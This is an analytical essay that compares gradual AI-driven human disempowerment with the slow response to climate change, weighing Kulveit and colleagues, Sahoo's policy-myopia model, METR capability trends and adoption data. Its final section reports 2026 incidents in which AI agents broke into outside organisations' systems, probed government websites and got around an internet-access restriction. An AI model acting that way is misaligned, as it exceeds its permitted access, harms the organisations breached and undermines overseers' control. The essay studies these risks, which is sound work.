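Cost makes AI-driven disempowerment harder to correct. Cheap solar power lets buyers help reduce emissions even if they care little about the climate. With AI, however, the cheap new technology causes the harm, and the alternative is to keep paying people. If AI continues to improve and human wages do not fall, that alternative will become relatively more expensive each year. A hospital that keeps enough trained staff to run without AI will have higher costs than one that does not, and its managers will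 struggle to justify the expense as long as nothing goes wrong.

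## Speed, reversibility and weakened institutions in the AI case

A long delay would do more damage with AI than it has done with CO2 if AI weakened the institutions that have to correct the harm, or if the harm grew faster. It would do less if people could undo the harm more easily than they can take CO2 out of the air.

### How people could lose the means of correction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. This need gives people influence without their trying, in addition to what they gain by voting or choosing what to buy. Such unplanned influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

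If AI takes over the work, people have less influence as both workers and customers. A firm that needs few workers has less reason to treat people well, and people without wages have less to spend, so their choices as customers matter less. Where firms or states already profit from something that harms people, AI would help them do it more effectively. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others. For example, a company that grows richer can buy more political influence and use it to get laws passed that make it richer still. Eventually people can no longer control resources or affect what happens to them, and in the extreme case they cannot get what they need to live.

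Taxes show how this could happen without any change in the law. Suppose a state collects 70 of every 100 units of revenue from people's work, and people work 10% less in protest when the government ignores them. The government then loses 7 units. If AI companies later provide 90 of the 100 units and people's work provides the other 10, the same protest costs the government only 1 unit, so it has less financial reason to listen to its citizens.

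Governments also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. Autonomous weapons would remove this check unless somebody designed a substitute.

Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier stage. People will probably compete with users of AI assistants before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If these users work faster and leave most of the judgement to the AI, important work could drift away from what people value. This would not appear in employment figures, because people would still hold the jobs.

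Kulveit and colleagues do not use climate policy as evidence, and their example of corporate lobbying is tobacco. The climate record supports their argument only in part, because it shows how slow institutions can be even when they work, but not what happens when the harm itself weakens those institutions.

States that live on oil revenue are probably the closest existing parallel to states living on AI revenue. *Position* (2026) argues that governments with plentiful oil income have little incentive to look after their citizens, and that the same would be true of governments living on AI revenue. It therefore recommends introducing token taxes before that incentive disappears. These would tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process.

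The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly prosperous, and the better parallel with AI is that their citizens cannot vote out their rulers. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is, so institutions that exist before oil money arrives can survive it. This is a reason to act early, but also to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable.

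### Who would lose influence, and who would resist

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, expects political remedies to remain available because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People probably will keep these powers formally, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. For instance, British bills still need the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. The monarchy is a poor precedent for a loss that nobody notices, though, because English kings lost much of their power in a civil war and a revolution.

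*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own companies and land. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages. Most people might lose influence, but a small group of investors, executives and officials would gain it.

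The notes also include the objection that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have no reason to let themselves be pushed aside. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would see the danger coming, and such a small group should be able to coordinate. This is a good objection. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power, even though AI does what people intend, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend), but that ratio is a guess.

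Owning capital offers less security than it may seem to, because property rights depend on the state enforcing them. People who live entirely on investments or a state pension have no wages to live on if they lose that income. Leaders may also accept a bargain that keeps them powerful for life and leaves AI in charge afterwards.

For most people, though, it makes little difference whether their influence passes to AI systems or to a few thousand other people, because they lose the means of correction either way. A small elite that kept control could still reverse the change, but it would have a reason to refuse, since it would stand to lose from the reversal as coal mine owners did from climate laws. The criticism is therefore stronger against the claim that all of humanity would lose power than against the claim that the public would.

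Handing decisions to a capable AI may well improve them for a time, but the risk is that nobody could take back control if the decisions got worse. Some people would welcome the transfer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so well-aligned AI could make better decisions on their behalf. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful loss of human power could be good, and compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people regret. But aristocrats lost power to other people and went on living under laws that those people also had to obey.

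In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He notes that feedback in the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues only reinforces the harm, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the European Union, the United States and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a loss of influence in one place need not become global.

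He has better historical evidence that resistance happens than that it succeeds, and he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when a strike of nearly five months won them limits on the use of AI. The strike worked because studios still needed writers, and it would achieve little against a studio that did not. Workers therefore have the most leverage early on, before there is much evidence of harm.

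### What a model of policy myopia can show

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, broadly accepts the argument but finds all the known solutions horrible. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes remedies and uses a mathematical model to argue that milder ones would fail. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

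Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems that rank information by how much attention it attracts would make this worse. Agencies would move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and would eventually lose the staff who could question an AI system's recommendations. The values written into those systems would then stay fixed while people's views changed.

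In the model, C is an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations, and D is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation. When staff do not use their capacity, it changes from one year to the next like this:

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09)

An institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, so it has about 6% left after 15 years and 2% after 20. Sahoo places the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, though different rates of loss give a range of 8 to 50 years. Safeguards such as registers in which people can challenge AI decisions only postpone that point.

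Sahoo treats the existence of a point of no return as a robust finding because it appears at every rate tested. But the equation guarantees decline. Capacity can fall or stay level, and nothing in the formula lets it rise, even though the paper reports a recovery under its strongest reforms. Suppose instead that an institution rebuilds 5% of its missing capacity each year while losing 17% of what it has. Capacity then settles at this share of its original level:

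0.05 / (0.05 + 0.17) ≈ 23%

That loss would be serious but stable, and the institution could recover from it by training more people. The main thing to find out is therefore whether institutions rebuild, and the model's answer to this is an assumption.

The rates come from other research, including studies of prison privatisation and short-term memory. Sahoo also checks the model against the United States budget, where spending on prevention supposedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, which makes $150 billion closer to 5%. Even with correct figures, a budget from before AGI could show only that crises crowd out spending on prevention, not that AI makes the loss permanent.

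The paper acknowledges that real institutions can change abruptly, that it examined only one country and that its rates are uncertain. Its method can illustrate how quickly unused skills would disappear if nobody replaced them, but it cannot show that this will happen. The proposed remedies, such as protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on certain decisions themselves, make sense even without the model, though they would make government slower and more expensive.

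### How much a harm grows during a lag

If something doubles at a steady rate, it is twice as large after one doubling time, four times as large after two and eight times as large after three. During a response lag it therefore grows by this factor:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

World fossil CO2 emissions were roughly 19.5 billion tonnes in 1979, the year of the Charney report, and are projected to reach nearly double that, 38.2 billion, in 2026. The excess of atmospheric CO2 over its pre-industrial level grew faster, to about two and a half times its 1979 size.

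The best-known growth rate for AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. They then estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete half the time. That task length had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported a doubling time of about four months.

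Three years is a realistic lag for a law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for similar models. The table shows how much various quantities would grow in three years. The adoption figure comes from a US Census Bureau survey.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth factor over three years |
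|---|---|---|
| World fossil CO2 emissions, 1979–2026 | Nearly 50 years | 1.04 |
| Share of US firms that use AI, 2025–26 | About 28 months | 2.5 |
| Task length, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 39 |
| Task length, 2026 estimates | 4 months | 512 |

A small change in the doubling time changes the result greatly. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would give a factor of about 5,000. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that length by May 2026. The table therefore supports the claim that AI capabilities can change greatly while a parliament debates one law, but it does not support a forecast of what models will be able to do in 2029.

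Task length measures a model's capability, and a 512-fold increase in it does not imply a 512-fold loss of human influence. People lose influence only if someone deploys the model, gives it decisions that people used to make, and cannot or will not take them back.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that these later steps will be slow, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Methods may improve within months, but adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Hospitals and courts have even more reason to be cautious, since their mistakes can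 cause serious harm and someone is legally responsible for them.

Counts of users can also make adoption look deeper than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If human influence declines only as fast as organisations hand over real decisions, the relevant rate is that of adoption, and societies have time to learn from early mistakes.

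The Census Bureau's survey largely supports them on speed. The share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, doubling about every 17 months. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share on that measure rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate it would double about every 28 months, a seventh as fast as the 2026 estimates for task length.

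The survey is weak evidence of AI's influence, however, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or AI decides every loan. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. This fits the view that organisations need time to make good use of AI.

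AI companies are an exception. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate, and people still supervised the work. But if the estimate is roughly right, an organisation built around AI can hand over work to it within months. National averages would hide a similar change in a few important institutions, such as an army or a central bank.

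Slow adoption helps only if people also use the time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they would, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops, people would have strong incentives to solve it, and powerful AI could help them. It therefore suggests leaving most of the work until later and concentrating on sudden dangers first.

Climate policy is evidence against relying on a problem's slow growth to leave time for correction, since climate change also grew slowly and the response lag has still lasted 38 years. The faster response to ozone depletion took about 14 years. If the share of American firms using AI kept doubling every 28 months, it would reach 88% in less than five years. Adoption will probably slow before then, as it usually does once most willing firms have adopted. Still, a 14-year lag could easily outlast the period in which firms and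 agencies decide how much to delegate to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that societies have years rather than months to respond. They are less likely to be right if they expect the extra time to produce a response by itself. AI could help shorten the delay in ways that have no parallel in climate policy, provided that its advice is reliable and those in power want to follow it.

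### What people could undo

Warming persists for centuries after people stop emitting CO2, whereas an operator can switch off an AI model in seconds. But dependence on AI accumulates as experienced staff leave, others stop practising their skills, and managers design procedures that work only with AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone is therefore not enough, since people could lose meaningful influence for years and still regain it.

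Recovery can be slow even when everyone knows how to achieve it. In 1981 the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and staffing took about a decade to return to normal. Planes kept flying because supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike took over. An agency that had automated the work years earlier might have no trained controllers left to take over.

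Suppose a welfare ministry has 1,000 caseworkers who can decide claims without AI, and needs at least 500 of them to keep running if its AI system fails. It stops hiring, and 10% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. In the seventh year the number falls below 500, although nobody outside the ministry would notice. If the ministry changes course after ten years, it has about 350 caseworkers left. If each can train one newcomer a year, it passes 500 again within a year. If it waits thirty years, it has only about 42, and getting back above 500 takes four years.

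In this example, a long delay slows recovery but does not prevent it, as long as some experts remain. Once they have all left, the ministry has to relearn the work from records, but even that would probably take years or decades rather than centuries.

Reversal may be harder politically. A government that wants to remove CO2 in 2080 will face a difficult technical task, but warming need not have deprived it of the authority to try. A public that has lost its influence over the state may have no way to order a reversal, even if the technical task is manageable. Early on, gradual disempowerment is therefore easier to reverse than climate change, but it could become harder later.

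### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies reacted to several incidents in 2026 within weeks. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

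Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, during training, another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had promised a much broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, which had been planned for October.

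These corrective responses took between a few days and several weeks, compared with decades for CO2, but they did not solve the problem immediately. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest training run. Some of Anthropic's breaches took more than three months to become public, even though computer break-ins leave records.

The pauses are weak evidence that anyone would respond as quickly to a gradual loss of influence. Each incident happened at an identifiable time, and the company involved could stop its own work without asking anyone else. The Hugging Face attack also had a victim with a strong reason to complain. When thousands of offices each delegate a little more, there is no such incident, and no single company could stop the change. Stopping would also be more disruptive, because a company that pauses training delays a future product, whereas a welfare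 office that switches off its AI may delay this month's payments.

Governments could make some of the gradual loss of human expertise visible by requiring important agencies to work without AI for a day each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. A failed test would have a date and a responsible official, and it would happen while the agency still had experts who could train others.
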